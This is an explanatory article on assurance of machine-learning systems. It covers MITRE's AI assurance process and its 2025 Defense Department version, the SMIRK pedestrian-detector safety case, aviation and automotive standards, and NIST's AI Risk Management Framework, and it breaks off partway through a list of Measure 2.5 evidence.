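# The MITRE AI assurance framework and assurance standards for machine-learning systems

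## What assurance means and why learned components are hard to assure

AI assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence that an AI system will do its job without unacceptable risk. Most of its ideas come from aviation, railways, medical devices and nuclear power, where engineers have to satisfy a regulator before a new machine goes into use. Those ideas assume that somebody wrote down how the machine should behave. That assumption fails for many AI systems because they contain a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

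Much of the guidance on AI assurance comes from three organisations. MITRE is an American non-profit that does research and engineering for the federal government. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US government's agency for measurement and standards. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies and often publishes jointly with its electrical counterpart, the IEC.

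MITRE's *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris et al., 2024) defines assurance as a process for discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life, so that the system works effectively for the people it affects. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin et al., 2025), which adapts MITRE's approach for the US Department of Defense, separates the process from its result. It defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system, used within its set scope, will do what it is meant to do and pose no unacceptable risk. This definition is more useful because a team can complete every step of a process and still lack those grounds. It requires only sufficient confidence, and some risk always remains.

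### The basic terms, on one example

A camera-based pedestrian detector that triggers a car's brakes illustrates the other terms. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built one called SMIRK, which runs only in a simulator, and published the full safety argument for its learned component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When an object is less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the matching part of the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, the car brakes at full power. A separate check, the "safety cage", rejects images that do not resemble the training data. The neural network is one component of the *AI-enabled system*, which also includes the radar, camera, safety cage, car and driver.

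SMIRK's assurance applies only within its *operating domain*, the conditions under which it should work. That domain is a narrow set of situations on rural roads, so the safety argument does not cover city streets.

A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, and *risk* combines the severity of a harmful event with its probability. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. The car may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it may brake hard when there is no pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. Missing a pedestrian has more severe consequences, but an attentive driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. A network that reports pedestrians more readily misses fewer of them but causes more ghost braking. Choosing the formula that ranks candidate networks is therefore a safety decision as well as a technical one.

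A *specification* is a precise statement of what a component must do. SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues translated this into numerical limits for the network. It may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and produce no more than 0.1% false detections per image within 80 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, it may miss a pedestrian in at most one frame. This sequence rule is stricter than the 7% limit. If misses fell at random, a network that missed exactly 7% of pedestrians would miss two or more frames in five about 4% of the time, four times what the rule permits. Real misses tend to cluster, since consecutive frames look alike.

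*Verification* checks the network against those figures. *Validation* checks whether they are the right figures: whether a 7% miss rate on simulated images is good enough for actual people on actual roads. A network can pass verification while the validation question goes unanswered. (Machine-learning developers use "validation data" to mean something else, the examples on which they tune a model before its final test.)

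A *claim* is a statement that the developers must show to be true, such as "the network misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres". *Evidence* is anything that supports a claim, such as test results, inspection records or a log of how the team collected its data. An *assurance case* is the structured argument that joins evidence to claims, usually drawn as a diagram. Reviewers check it for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt one of its parts. SMIRK's assurance case contains 34 artefacts, although it covers only one network in a deliberately tiny operating domain.

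### Four kinds of document

People in the field use "framework" and "standard" loosely, for documents about quite different things.

A risk framework gives guidance on how an organisation can find, rank and treat its risks. Examples are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 31000, which covers all kinds of organisational risk. A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes. For instance, ISO 13485 sets quality-management requirements for makers of medical devices, and a certificate under it covers the maker and its procedures, not how well any particular device performs.

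A technical standard for a product sets requirements for the product itself or for the engineering that produces it. The main one for road vehicles is ISO 26262, a functional safety standard that covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts it for AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that engineers break down a vehicle function's safety requirements and allocate some of them to the AI system inside it. An assurance case covers one system in one particular use, and the system's developers normally write it.

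A supplier of braking systems may follow NIST's framework and hold a management-system certificate, yet have a detector that misses people in heavy rain. Neither document would reveal this. A product standard would come closer to revealing it, but only an assurance case contains an argument about that specific detector on the specific roads where it is used. These kinds of document are less distinct in practice, because product standards for software also largely prescribe how to develop it.

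### How engineers assure conventional software

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) states the principle behind ISO 26262, which is that developers who work with adequate rigour can reduce the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. Confidence in the software comes from how developers built it rather than from measuring how often it fails.

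Aviation regulators such as the American FAA and the European EASA use a document called DO-178C when they approve commercial airborne software. DO-178C requires traceability. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that each requirement must lead to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check that code, and the results of those tests. Every line of code must also lead back to a requirement, so that each line is there for a reason (*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, 2023).

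SMIRK's calculation of time to collision could go through this process easily. In its simplest form, it divides distance by closing speed, so a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a person standing 80 metres away has four seconds. An engineer can write the rule down, point to the few lines of code that implement it, and test them just above the threshold, just below it and with a closing speed of zero. If a test fails, the fault lies in those lines or in the rule.

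The other practice is to match rigour to the severity of failure. DO-178C has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) tells applicants to satisfy all the objectives for their level. Severity also determines how rare a failure must be. In an illustrative analysis by Durand and colleagues, a wrong reading of the aircraft's pitch is catastrophic and may occur at most once in a billion landing approaches, while failure to detect the runway is "major" and may occur at most once in ten thousand.

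IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems and the parent of ISO 26262, works in a similar way. It defines four safety integrity levels, with level 4 for the highest risks. The techniques required by its software part depend on the level. The current edition dates from 2010, before deep learning reached cars and aircraft. According to the 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?*, a new edition will appear in early 2027.

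### Where a neural network breaks the chain

The first difficulty in assuring a learned component is specifying what it must do. A car required to "detect pedestrians", for example, should brake for people on foot, but also for a person in a wheelchair, a child on a scooter and someone who has fallen over. Salay and Czarnecki argue that rules can only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and that people also need examples to convey them. A partial specification is still useful, and *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) lists what one should cover, including pose, activity, lighting, clothing and how much of the body is hidden. No such list is ever complete, and none explains how to recognize a person from pixels.

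Developers therefore use training data in place of the missing rule. Salay and Czarnecki reject this substitution because a specification covers every input of a certain kind, possibly infinitely many, whereas a training set covers only the examples in it and may not represent the rest. The situations that matter most for safety are often rare, so the data may contain few of them. *PCICF* (2025) repeats an example from ISO 21448, the vehicle standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, in which a detection algorithm ignores a skateboarder because the people in its training data moved at walking speed. The software may be working as its programmers intended, and the fault is that nobody thought to collect data on people moving faster.

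Durand and colleagues give three reasons why the link from requirement to implementation fails. First, a network may have millions of parameters, and different subsets are active for different inputs, so no one can trace the effect of a single parameter on the output. Second, the parameter values come from training, not from physics or a written requirement. Third, the intermediate layers form representations that people cannot interpret. An engineer therefore has no faulty line of code to correct when SMIRK's network misses a man holding an umbrella.

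A detector like SMIRK's is hard to assure because an engineer has no way to reason from its output on one image to its output on the next. Tests on a single image are repeatable, since a trained network that has stopped learning can return the same output every time for the same image. Durand and colleagues confine their method to models of this kind. Some accounts instead attribute the difficulty to randomness, which is the wrong explanation for such a detector. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), for example, quotes an EASA-backed study as saying that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic", and goes on to treat neural networks as non-deterministic.

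Code coverage, one of the main measures used in software testing, is also of little use for neural networks. It measures how much of the code the tests run, which matters in conventional software because a branch that never ran may hide a bug. But a neural network runs much the same arithmetic whatever the input. *DeepXplore* (2017) reported that ten randomly chosen inputs exercised 100% of the code of every network it examined, but activated no more than 34% of the neurons in any of them. The paper proposed counting activated neurons instead, but later research on this idea has had disappointing results. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers and describes several studies in which higher neuron coverage did not go with finding more errors, and others in which its link to robustness was weak. A rival measure, which scores how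 unusual an input looks to the network compared with its training data, did better at indicating errors, but none of these measures is yet as useful to testers as code coverage is for conventional software.

Repairs to learned components are also hard to assure. An engineer who corrects the time-to-collision function changes a few lines and can work out which tests to repeat, whereas retraining a network can alter every weight at once. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, compared an image classifier with its successor on the categories both had learned. The error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the test images went from right to wrong, about one in twelve of those the old model had classified correctly. The successor was a larger network with twice as many categories to learn, so this was a bigger change than a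 routine update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) describes the same effect in language models. A retrained braking system may perform better on average but fail on a kind of pedestrian that the old version handled well, and test results for the old version cannot rule that out.

Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of ISO 26262 still applies to learned components. They judged which of its recommended methods an engineer could still use, giving "highly recommended" methods double weight. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain. With a specification but a network that nobody can interpret, 97% of the testing methods remain but only 26% of the verification methods. A pedestrian detector has neither a full specification nor a readable implementation, so it keeps at most about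 half of the testing methods and 26% of the verification methods. The scores are rough and rest on two people's judgement, but they show that people can still run tests, with much less to check the results against.

### What it means to verify an assurance case

The question "can this assurance case be verified?" hides three others, and the answers may differ for the same system.

A reviewer checks whether the argument is valid, meaning that the main claim would follow if every supporting statement were true. Suppose an assurance case moves from "the network meets its targets on simulated images" to "the car brakes safely on country roads". The reviewer can reject that step without running any tests, because it depends on an unstated claim that the simulated images are sufficiently like real ones.

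Logic alone cannot settle whether the evidence is true and sufficient. Someone has to establish that the test images played no part in training, that their labels are correct and that they cover the operating domain. Borg and colleagues concede that their synthetic images are especially weak for negative examples, the objects that are not pedestrians, so the ghost-braking figure is the least trustworthy. They maintain that their evidence is sufficient for SMIRK in its simulator, but warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. These positions are consistent because the evidence supports only a claim about the simulator.

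Researchers can sometimes prove a property of the learned component itself. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) distinguishes worst-case guarantees, which formal proof can provide, from statistical guarantees, which may miss rare events, and from testing, which gives no formal guarantee. Researchers have proved exact safety properties of a neural network for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, though *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit of such methods at a few thousand neurons. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) instead checks a network at every point of a grid laid over its possible inputs. This is feasible when the inputs are a handful of numbers, but not when they are images, because even a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades has more than 10^2,400 possible versions.

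An engineer may be able to prove that slightly brightening a given photograph never changes the network's answer. To prove that the network detects every pedestrian, the engineer would first have to state mathematically which images contain one. Faster computers would ease the problem of size, but the engineer would still need that definition.

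## MITRE's four-step process and the assurance plan it produces

Few developers can prove that a learned component is safe, so most have to build confidence from risk analysis, tests and safeguards. In June 2024 Robbins and colleagues published MITRE's process for organising that work. It has four steps: discover assurance needs, characterise and prioritise risks, evaluate the risks, and manage them. As the team works through them, it fills in an *assurance plan*, a living document that records how it assured the system and how it will maintain that assurance. The team should finish all four steps before anyone uses the system, repeat them until it reaches the level of assurance it wants, and return to them if the system or its surroundings change.

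Most of this process would be familiar to a safety engineer, because Robbins and colleagues built it on existing standards, including ISO 14971, which covers risk management for medical devices, and NIST's SP 800-30, a guide to assessing security risks. Their main addition is to cover failures that merely make a system less useful, whereas conventional safety analysis deals with injury and damage. Under MITRE's definition, a hospital robot that never hurts anyone but wastes the nurses' time has an assurance problem. Robbins and colleagues also put more effort into finding risks, because engineers understand the risks of AI less well than those of, say, factory machinery.

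### What goes into the plan

The plan has 13 parts in three groups. The PM parts cover management of the assurance process, the SC parts characterise the system, and the LA parts set out how to maintain assurance over the system's life.

| Part | Content | Step that fills it |
|---|---|---|
| PM1 | The process tailored to this system, with a list of activities | 1 |
| PM2 | Resources and a timeline for each activity, including its review and approval | 1 |
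| PM3 | The people who carry out each activity and those who approve the outcome | 1 |
| PM4 | The organisation's AI governance policies and their effect on the process | 1 |
| SC1 | The mission problem, the proposed system, its expected uses, their scope and their effects | 1 |
| SC2 | The needs and requirements to assure, with reasons; every requirement must be testable | 1 |
| SC3 | The risk assessment, covering hazards, harms and their likelihood | 2 and 3, revised in 4 |
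| LA1 | Rules for recording, maintaining and sharing assurance information | 4 |
| LA2 | Configuration management, which keeps the correct versions and settings in use | 4 |
| LA3 | Change management: the work that a change requires, and the changes that send the team back through the process | 4 |
| LA4 | Issue management: how people report problems, who resolves them and by when | 4 |
| LA5 | Monitoring: who watches the system in use, and how | 4 |
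| LA6 | Verification and validation: tests of the requirements and risks, and a check that the system meets its assurance needs | 4 |

Some of these parts describe the system, such as SC1, which explains to a buyer what the system is for. Others are instructions, such as LA5, which assigns someone to monitor the system after delivery. Robbins and colleagues intend the plan for the people who decide whether to build, buy, deploy or restrict the system.

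LA6 contains the test protocol, but oddly the team completes it in the fourth step, after doing the testing in the third. In practice, a team would have to draft LA6 before testing and finish it afterward. The process allows this because the plan can be at different stages of completion during development.

### The four steps

The first step starts from a mission problem and a proposed AI system to solve it. The team breaks down the intended use, the technology and the expected effects. It then looks for what could go wrong, including foreseeable misuse, and draws on known problems with similar systems. From this, the team lists the assurance needs and any conflicts between them, such as the trade-off between missed pedestrians and ghost braking in SMIRK, the pedestrian detector.

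By the end of this step, the team has written all the PM parts, along with SC1 and SC2. SC2 is the hardest to write for a learned component because its requirements must be testable. Someone has to turn "detect pedestrians" into numerical limits, as SMIRK's developers did. Robbins and colleagues offer no method for doing this.

In the second step, the team uses its list of assurance needs and the details of the system's design to estimate how severe each possible harm would be, how likely it is and how much of it the organisation can tolerate. These estimates are qualitative and come from experts, published sources and preliminary tests. The team then ranks the risks by their potential effect on the mission.

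That ranking matters most for systems built on general-purpose models. Language models are well known to invent facts sometimes, but an agency cannot tell from this what happens when its policy search tool invents an exemption and a clerk applies it. The ranked estimates form a first version of SC3.

In the third step, the team replaces estimates with evidence. A full test plan covers the algorithm alone, the integrated system, people working with it, and its use in realistic conditions. How much of this a team does depends on the assessment's purpose. Early in development, a few users trying a paper mock-up may reveal unexpected problems, and precise measurement can wait. Before purchase or deployment, the same risks need rigorous tests. The team uses the results to complete SC3 and may have to repeat earlier steps if the assessment still has gaps.

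The rough estimates in the second step help decide which risks get thorough testing in the third, so a risk that the team underrates at first may never get the test that would correct the error. Repeating the process helps only if something prompts the team to look at that risk again.

In the fourth step, the team decides what to do about each evaluated risk. Robbins and colleagues use the options in NIST's guidance on information security, which include avoiding, reducing, sharing and transferring a risk. The team can reduce a risk through technical changes, such as altering the system's architecture, or procedural ones, such as restricting access to sensitive data or training staff. The team then has to remeasure performance and residual risk, because every fix changes the system. It updates SC3 with the new figures and writes the six LA parts.

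The process also produces a statement of the level of assurance for each of the system's functions, but Robbins and colleagues supply no scale of levels, which makes the statement less informative. They acknowledge that the field still needs standards linking the consequences of a system's failure to the amount of assurance it should have, and compare the field to cybersecurity two decades ago. Aviation has such a standard in DO-178C. Under MITRE's process, each organisation decides how much assurance is enough, and a buyer may still reject the residual risk after reading the finished plan.

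In MITRE's outline of roles, developers write the assurance plan while they build the system, but in a government purchase the job best suits the program office, the part of an agency that runs the acquisition, working with the vendor. Testers then examine the risks and mitigations independently, a regulator or its equivalent authorises deployment, and monitors take over once the system is in use. For a drone whose flight software uses AI, the manufacturer's plan would list the rules that apply, such as DO-178C, and the points where no rule yet covers the AI component.

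### The hospital robot

MITRE tried the process on five systems. Robbins and colleagues describe one trial in detail, that of a prototype robot that measures hospital patients' vital signs without touching them. The robot receives a task from a clinician, drives to the patient's room, takes the measurements with a camera and enters them in the medical record. According to slides that MITRE (2024) published that August, the team bought a general-purpose robot and installed MITRE's own software for autonomy and measurement. MITRE had therefore built much of the system it assessed.

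The team wrote the PM parts of the plan first, then the SC parts while building the robot. Some of the assurance needs the team found would not appear in an ordinary safety analysis. For example, patients and clinicians have to accept the robot, so the team treated annoying or time-wasting behaviour as something to prevent.

Two hazards stood out when the team ranked the risks. The robot might misidentify a patient and put one person's readings in another's record, which could lead to the wrong treatment. The team also expected the robot to get lost often, which would usually delay a patient's assessment and treatment or just waste time. Tests supported both judgements, and the team redesigned the robot.

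To prevent misidentification, the team designed the software so that the robot would accept the wrong person only if several unlikely, independent failures occurred together. The slides list examples of the methods it used, such as checking wristbands and confirming the patient's name and date of birth, which hospital staff already rely on.

How much protection this gives depends on whether the checks fail independently. Suppose each of three checks lets the wrong patient through once in 100 times. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million times. But a confused patient may agree to any name and any date of birth that the robot reads out. If that causes every failure of those two checks, they always fail together, and all three fail once in 10,000 times, which is 100 times as often. Robbins and colleagues publish no failure rates for the checks and no test of their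 independence.

For the second hazard, the team added a separate positioning system, which Robbins and colleagues liken to indoor GPS, to check the robot's own estimate of its location. They present it as a way to limit the harm when the robot gets lost, whereas the slides describe additional software that makes the robot better at navigating. These benefits need different tests. A tester would check the first by making the robot get lost and seeing whether it detected the error, and the second by counting how often it got lost.

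In both cases the team added a check around a fallible function instead of trying to show that the function never fails. SMIRK's safety cage does the same. This approach is sensible when nobody can fully specify a component, but it catches only failures that a second source of information can expose. For example, checking a name and date of birth can reveal a wrong patient but not a wrong pulse reading from the right patient. Robbins and colleagues report no error rate for the camera measurements.

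The team then repeated the process and found 58 risks relevant to the completed system. (The slides instead present the 58 as the list from which the two leading hazards emerged.) The new parts had introduced new ways to fail, such as a wristband reader rejecting the right patient. The team designed the system so that such failures would do no harm, and tested it offline, in simulation, on the robot itself and with human participants. It concluded that it had controlled the risks adequately, but noted components it could still improve. Readers cannot check that conclusion because Robbins and colleagues do not report how many trials the team ran, how often the robot failed in them or what would have counted as inadequate.

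The team also wrote the LA parts but did not carry them out, so the pilot tried out the process only up to deployment. The change-management plan, for example, requires a review, automatic tests and sometimes further evaluation before anyone alters the system. It is unknown whether those tests would catch a retrained model that had improved on average but got worse at something important.

### The other pilots and their lessons

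Two of the other four pilots have published findings. One examined a microscope that uses AI and an augmented-reality display to help pathologists find cancer. According to the MITRE slides, the team wrote software that altered the microscope's images in ways that occur in ordinary use, by changing the focus and lighting, adding the coloured distortion that lenses cause, and darkening the edges. These changes caused problems in identifying potentially cancerous cells. MITRE gave the company a report on the risks and possible mitigations, and suggested refining the technology before clinical use.

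This is the most informative of the pilots for a learned component. The team chose distortions that could plausibly occur in a laboratory and observed their effect. This is a simple test for distribution shift, the difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. But the slides do not include how much performance fell or how strong the distortions were.

The other pilot looked at systems that check identity documents and faces, apparently the "biometric system" on Robbins and colleagues' list. MITRE found that these systems did not capture images consistently, that face verification worked less well for some demographic groups, and that users could not tell how the systems reached their decisions. Staff might also trust the systems too much or hardly use them. Forged data could pass document checks, so MITRE suggested looking documents up in an online database when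 security needs are high.

The other two pilots covered a policy search tool and a system that recommends courses of action. Robbins and colleagues name both but describe neither separately. They report that in one of the five pilots, without saying which, the designers had failed to capture knowledge specific to the use, so some of the system's outputs were invalid. No standard metric would have revealed this, and they conclude that a database of assurance methods cannot cover every concern.

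The other lessons are about running the process. A team needs to settle its scope early, because AI problems overlap with ordinary ones such as compliance with federal accessibility rules. One fault can lead to several harms, and one harm can have several causes, so a single fix may leave other ways for a harm to occur. Developers, users and assessors often use the same words for different things and spend much of their time working out what each other means. The lesson that is perhaps most useful to a busy agency is that a team can stop after any step and still have something of value, since even the list of assurance needs from the first step can influence the design.

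The pilots show that a team can apply the process to quite different systems and produce specific findings, but MITRE had no comparison group to show that it works better than the alternatives. MITRE could have asked a second team to assess the same robot using only ISO 14971, then compared the two lists of hazards. The second team would very probably have found the wrong-patient hazard too, because hospitals were guarding against it long before they used robots. The pilots also provide no failure rates from the field, so nobody can tell whether the risks that the teams ranked as minor were minor, or whether the redesigned robot harms fewer patients than the original would have.

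### The laboratory's tools

MITRE ran the pilots in its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab, which opened in March 2024. Robbins and colleagues list eight tools that the lab would use, three of which support the process directly. A protocol guides discussions with users and developers in the first step. A searchable knowledge base holds metrics, datasets and accounts of earlier assessments, and templates help a team write the plan.

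The other five have narrower uses. They are a sandbox for testing language-model applications, a guide to red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), a web platform for experiments with human users, a program that helps acquisition staff read vendors' responses, and the mitigations section of ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. By August the slides listed 12 capabilities, including two rooms with instruments for observing how people work with AI.

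In 2026, the web page that accompanies the paper by Robbins and colleagues listed only two tools, ATLAS and Dioptra. Dioptra, a software platform for testing the trustworthiness of AI, is on neither of the 2024 lists. MITRE may still use the other tools on those lists internally or share them with sponsors. But the page has no plan template or knowledge base, which would do the most to make the process repeatable. A company that wants to follow the process has the description of the 13 parts but must work out the format itself.

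### The 2025 version for the Defense Department

MITRE wrote its process for any sector. Ariel Kapusta, one of its five authors, then led a version for the US Department of Defense, published in 2025. Five of that version's seven authors worked at the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), one at MITRE and one at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

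The department already had procedures for testing performance, safety, cybersecurity and ethics. Kapusta and colleagues argue that separate offices run these procedures and miss AI risks that span more than one of them. In their example, a security team looks for familiar software vulnerabilities in a robot while a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither considers that an attacker could show the robot's camera a printed pattern that makes it move dangerously, so the robot passes every review but remains unsafe. Separate reviews also waste time because developers repeat tests and rewrite the same report for different offices.

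Their remedy is to gather all the evidence into a single assurance case for one top-level claim. The claim turns their definition of assurance into a statement about the system: within its defined scope and throughout its life, it will achieve its intended outcomes and introduce no unacceptable risk. The process has three phases:

1. *Prepare for assurance.* The developers begin with a capability need and a proposed system. They describe both, identify the AI components and break the top-level claim down into smaller claims. They also decide what kinds of evidence each claim needs, who will review the case and how reviewers will accept it. Protocols for maintaining assurance belong in this phase too, much earlier than in the 2024 process.
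2. *Establish assurance.* The developers plan and conduct assessments, analyse the results, make improvements and check that the improvements work. "Assessment" includes inspections, surveys and simulations as well as tests. The case grows with each round, and the phase ends only when the designated stakeholders accept the case for the top-level claim.
3. *Maintain assurance.* Once the system is in the field, its operators and developers monitor it, control changes, deal with incidents and reassess it at regular intervals. A major change or an unexpected risk can send it back to an earlier phase.

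The assurance plan has a smaller role in 2025 than in 2024, when it held everything the team learned about the system's assurance, including the risk assessment. It now sets out how the team will establish and maintain assurance, and the assurance case contains the argument that the team has succeeded.

The 2024 plan's risk assessment lists the risk that the hospital robot misidentifies a patient, along with its severity, its likelihood, the identity checks that control it and the risk that remains. In an assurance case, the developers would have to support a claim such as "the robot enters each reading in the record of the patient it measured". That claim depends on two others: that each identity check rejects wrong patients often enough, and that the checks do not fail together. A table of risks can easily omit the second claim, whereas stating it in an assurance case lets a reviewer see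 that it has no evidence.

The claims version also defines more clearly when the process ends. Robbins and colleagues tell a team to continue until it reaches "the desired level of assurance", but don't say who has to be satisfied. Kapusta and colleagues call a system *assured* when the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it.

However, reviewers can accept a case without good grounds for confidence. They may do so under pressure to field a system, which then counts as assured anyway. A cautious reviewer may also reject a case despite good evidence. The framework relies on transparency to protect against both errors, since anyone with access to the case can see which evidence supports which claim, though in defence work few people may have that access.

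Kapusta and colleagues leave each program to set acceptable levels of performance and risk and to choose its methods for assessing risk and evaluating the system. The framework has no thresholds that would make it obvious when a program has accepted a system it should have rejected. Two programs could reach opposite decisions about the same kind of detector with the same miss rate. The framework also does not assign roles. The developers write the protocols and criteria by which stakeholders will express their confidence, so in a program with weak oversight, the people who want approval may largely set the terms for getting it.

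Leaving these things open makes sense because the department buys logistics software as well as weapons, and no single error rate would suit both. It also lets a program reuse work already done under an existing standard, such as MIL-STD-882E, the department's system safety standard, from which the framework takes its definition of risk. Kapusta and colleagues concede that the process needs more detail before programs can apply it, and they propose templates, guides, worked examples and a database of common hazards as future work.

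### Whether the department has adopted it

There is no public sign that the department requires the framework. Kapusta and colleagues present it as a proposal, and the department's clearance of their paper in March 2025 only permitted publication.

The best outside evidence comes from *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026). In November 2025, Lugo and Davis searched official repositories for the documents that staff may use when they buy software. Their list includes three CDAO documents on AI, all from 2023 or 2024, but not the MITRE framework. They then followed a hypothetical AI program and a conventional software program through the planning phase of the department's software acquisition process. The official guidance adequately covered cybersecurity and modular development, but gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing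 models, deciding when to retrain them and handling declining performance. Supplementary documents offer advice on some of these matters, but each program office must find and interpret it. Kapusta and colleagues meant their framework to fill these gaps, among others.

The department does have binding rules for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, which show whether a system works in realistic military use. The rules are in a manual that took effect in December 2024 (DoD, 2024). Testers must use an independent dataset that shares no examples with the data used to train, tune or test the model and that includes conditions unlike those in the training data. They may not show this dataset to the developers. They must also evaluate the model inside the complete system, with its human operators. These rules are more specific than anything in either version of the MITRE process. But the manual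 applies mainly to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature.

Other guidance is advisory. Slides from the Cybersecurity and Information Systems Information Analysis Center, a defence information service, explain that instructions and manuals state what the department requires, while guidebooks explain how to do it (CSIAC, 2025). One guidebook, DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published that February, covers testing during development. A companion volume on autonomous systems (DoD, 2025) followed in September, after the framework had appeared. A separate DoD cybersecurity guide offers best practices and lets the department's components choose how to meet existing requirements.

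CDAO, where most of the framework's authors worked, promotes a different product, the *AI Assurance (AIA) Toolkit*. This self-evaluation resource, formerly called the Responsible AI Toolkit, can be used by a team at any stage of a project. In slides from September 2025, Johnson (2025), the department's chief of Responsible AI, describes how the toolkit selects questions according to the user's role and links the risks it identifies to tools for addressing them. A team could use its answers as evidence in an assurance case. But a self-evaluation does not require anyone outside the team to accept an argument, the step that distinguishes Kapusta and colleagues' framework. In early 2026, CDAO's web page on AI assurance contained only the words "Coming Soon".

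The office has since changed its name, and in August 2025 the department moved it from under the Deputy Secretary to the research and engineering branch, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, which audits for Congress. In January 2026 the Secretary issued a strategy that prioritises speed. GAO recommends that the office define roles and responsibilities in the forum where officials discuss responsible AI, and address its staffing needs. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the oversight team had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. Components of the department had by then reported 378 uses of AI, and three people could not review an assurance case for each, even if the framework became mandatory.

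In autumn 2026 the department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI). The change does not alter existing regulations or imply that the systems have become more capable (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The office has also cut back its public website, which by late November named only two officials, making it harder for outsiders to learn who is responsible for assurance.

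Congress may settle the matter by requiring a new framework. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defence act, orders the department to set up a team under the head of this office by June 2026. The team must produce a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models by June 2027, and the department must assess all its major AI systems by January 2028. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, documentation requirements and periods for validating models, and the team must match the level of assessment to the risk of each use.

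The law thus calls for some of the detail that Kapusta and colleagues left out. It does not mention assurance cases, and the standards it requires are for models, whereas the hospital robot's hazards arose from the whole system. The team can build on the 2025 framework, but the law does not require it to.

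## How NIST's risk framework differs from MITRE's process

The framework Congress has ordered will apply only to the Defense Department. For other American organisations, the best-known guidance on AI risk is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which came out 17 months before MITRE's process. A 2020 act directed NIST to write it. NIST describes it as voluntary, "non-sector specific, and use-case agnostic", so a bank and a carmaker can both use it.

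A team that follows MITRE's process works on one system and produces a document about it. NIST's framework is for organisations, some of which run hundreds of AI systems. It lists results that an organisation should achieve in managing the risks of all its systems, but does not specify how to achieve them.

### Functions, characteristics and profiles

NIST sorts these results into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each function has categories, and the categories have 72 subcategories in total. A subcategory is usually a sentence or two describing one result, such as having an inventory of the organisation's AI systems.

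| Function | What the organisation does | Subcategories | Example for a carmaker's pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and training for AI risk | 19 | Makes its executives responsible for decisions about the detector's risks |
| Map | Describes a system's purpose, setting and possible effects | 18 | Records that the detector is for country roads and could cause ghost braking |
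| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 22 | Finds out how often the detector misses people |
| Manage | Ranks the risks, responds to them and prepares for failures | 13 | Decides whether to release the detector and how to switch it off if it misbehaves |

Govern applies across the organisation, while teams usually apply the other three functions to a particular system. NIST expects most users to begin with Govern and then Map, but it does not require a set order and lets them choose the subcategories that suit them.

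The framework also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. It should be:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. A detector that misses pedestrians is unsafe, even if it protects their privacy well. NIST also warns that the characteristics can conflict, and it leaves organisations to decide how to balance them. For example, to check that a detector finds wheelchair users as reliably as people on foot, a carmaker needs footage that labels people as wheelchair users, which intrudes on their privacy.

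An organisation can adapt the framework by writing a *profile*, a version fitted to a particular use, such as hiring. It can also write one profile of its current practice and another of the practice it wants, then work to close the gap between them. A carmaker's current profile might record that it tests detectors only in simulation, and its target profile might add trials with dummies on a test track. Other profiles cover a technology that many sectors use. NIST does not prescribe a template for profiles.

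### One subcategory, followed to the evidence

Measure 2.5 shows how much work a single subcategory can involve. It has two parts. The organisation should demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, and it should document how far that result holds outside the conditions in which the developers built the system. A carmaker applying this to a detector like SMIRK might keep a file containing:

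- the detector's intended use and operating domain, which the team has already described under Map
- the numerical limits, such as SMIRK's 7% limit on missed pedestrians, with the reasons for choosing them
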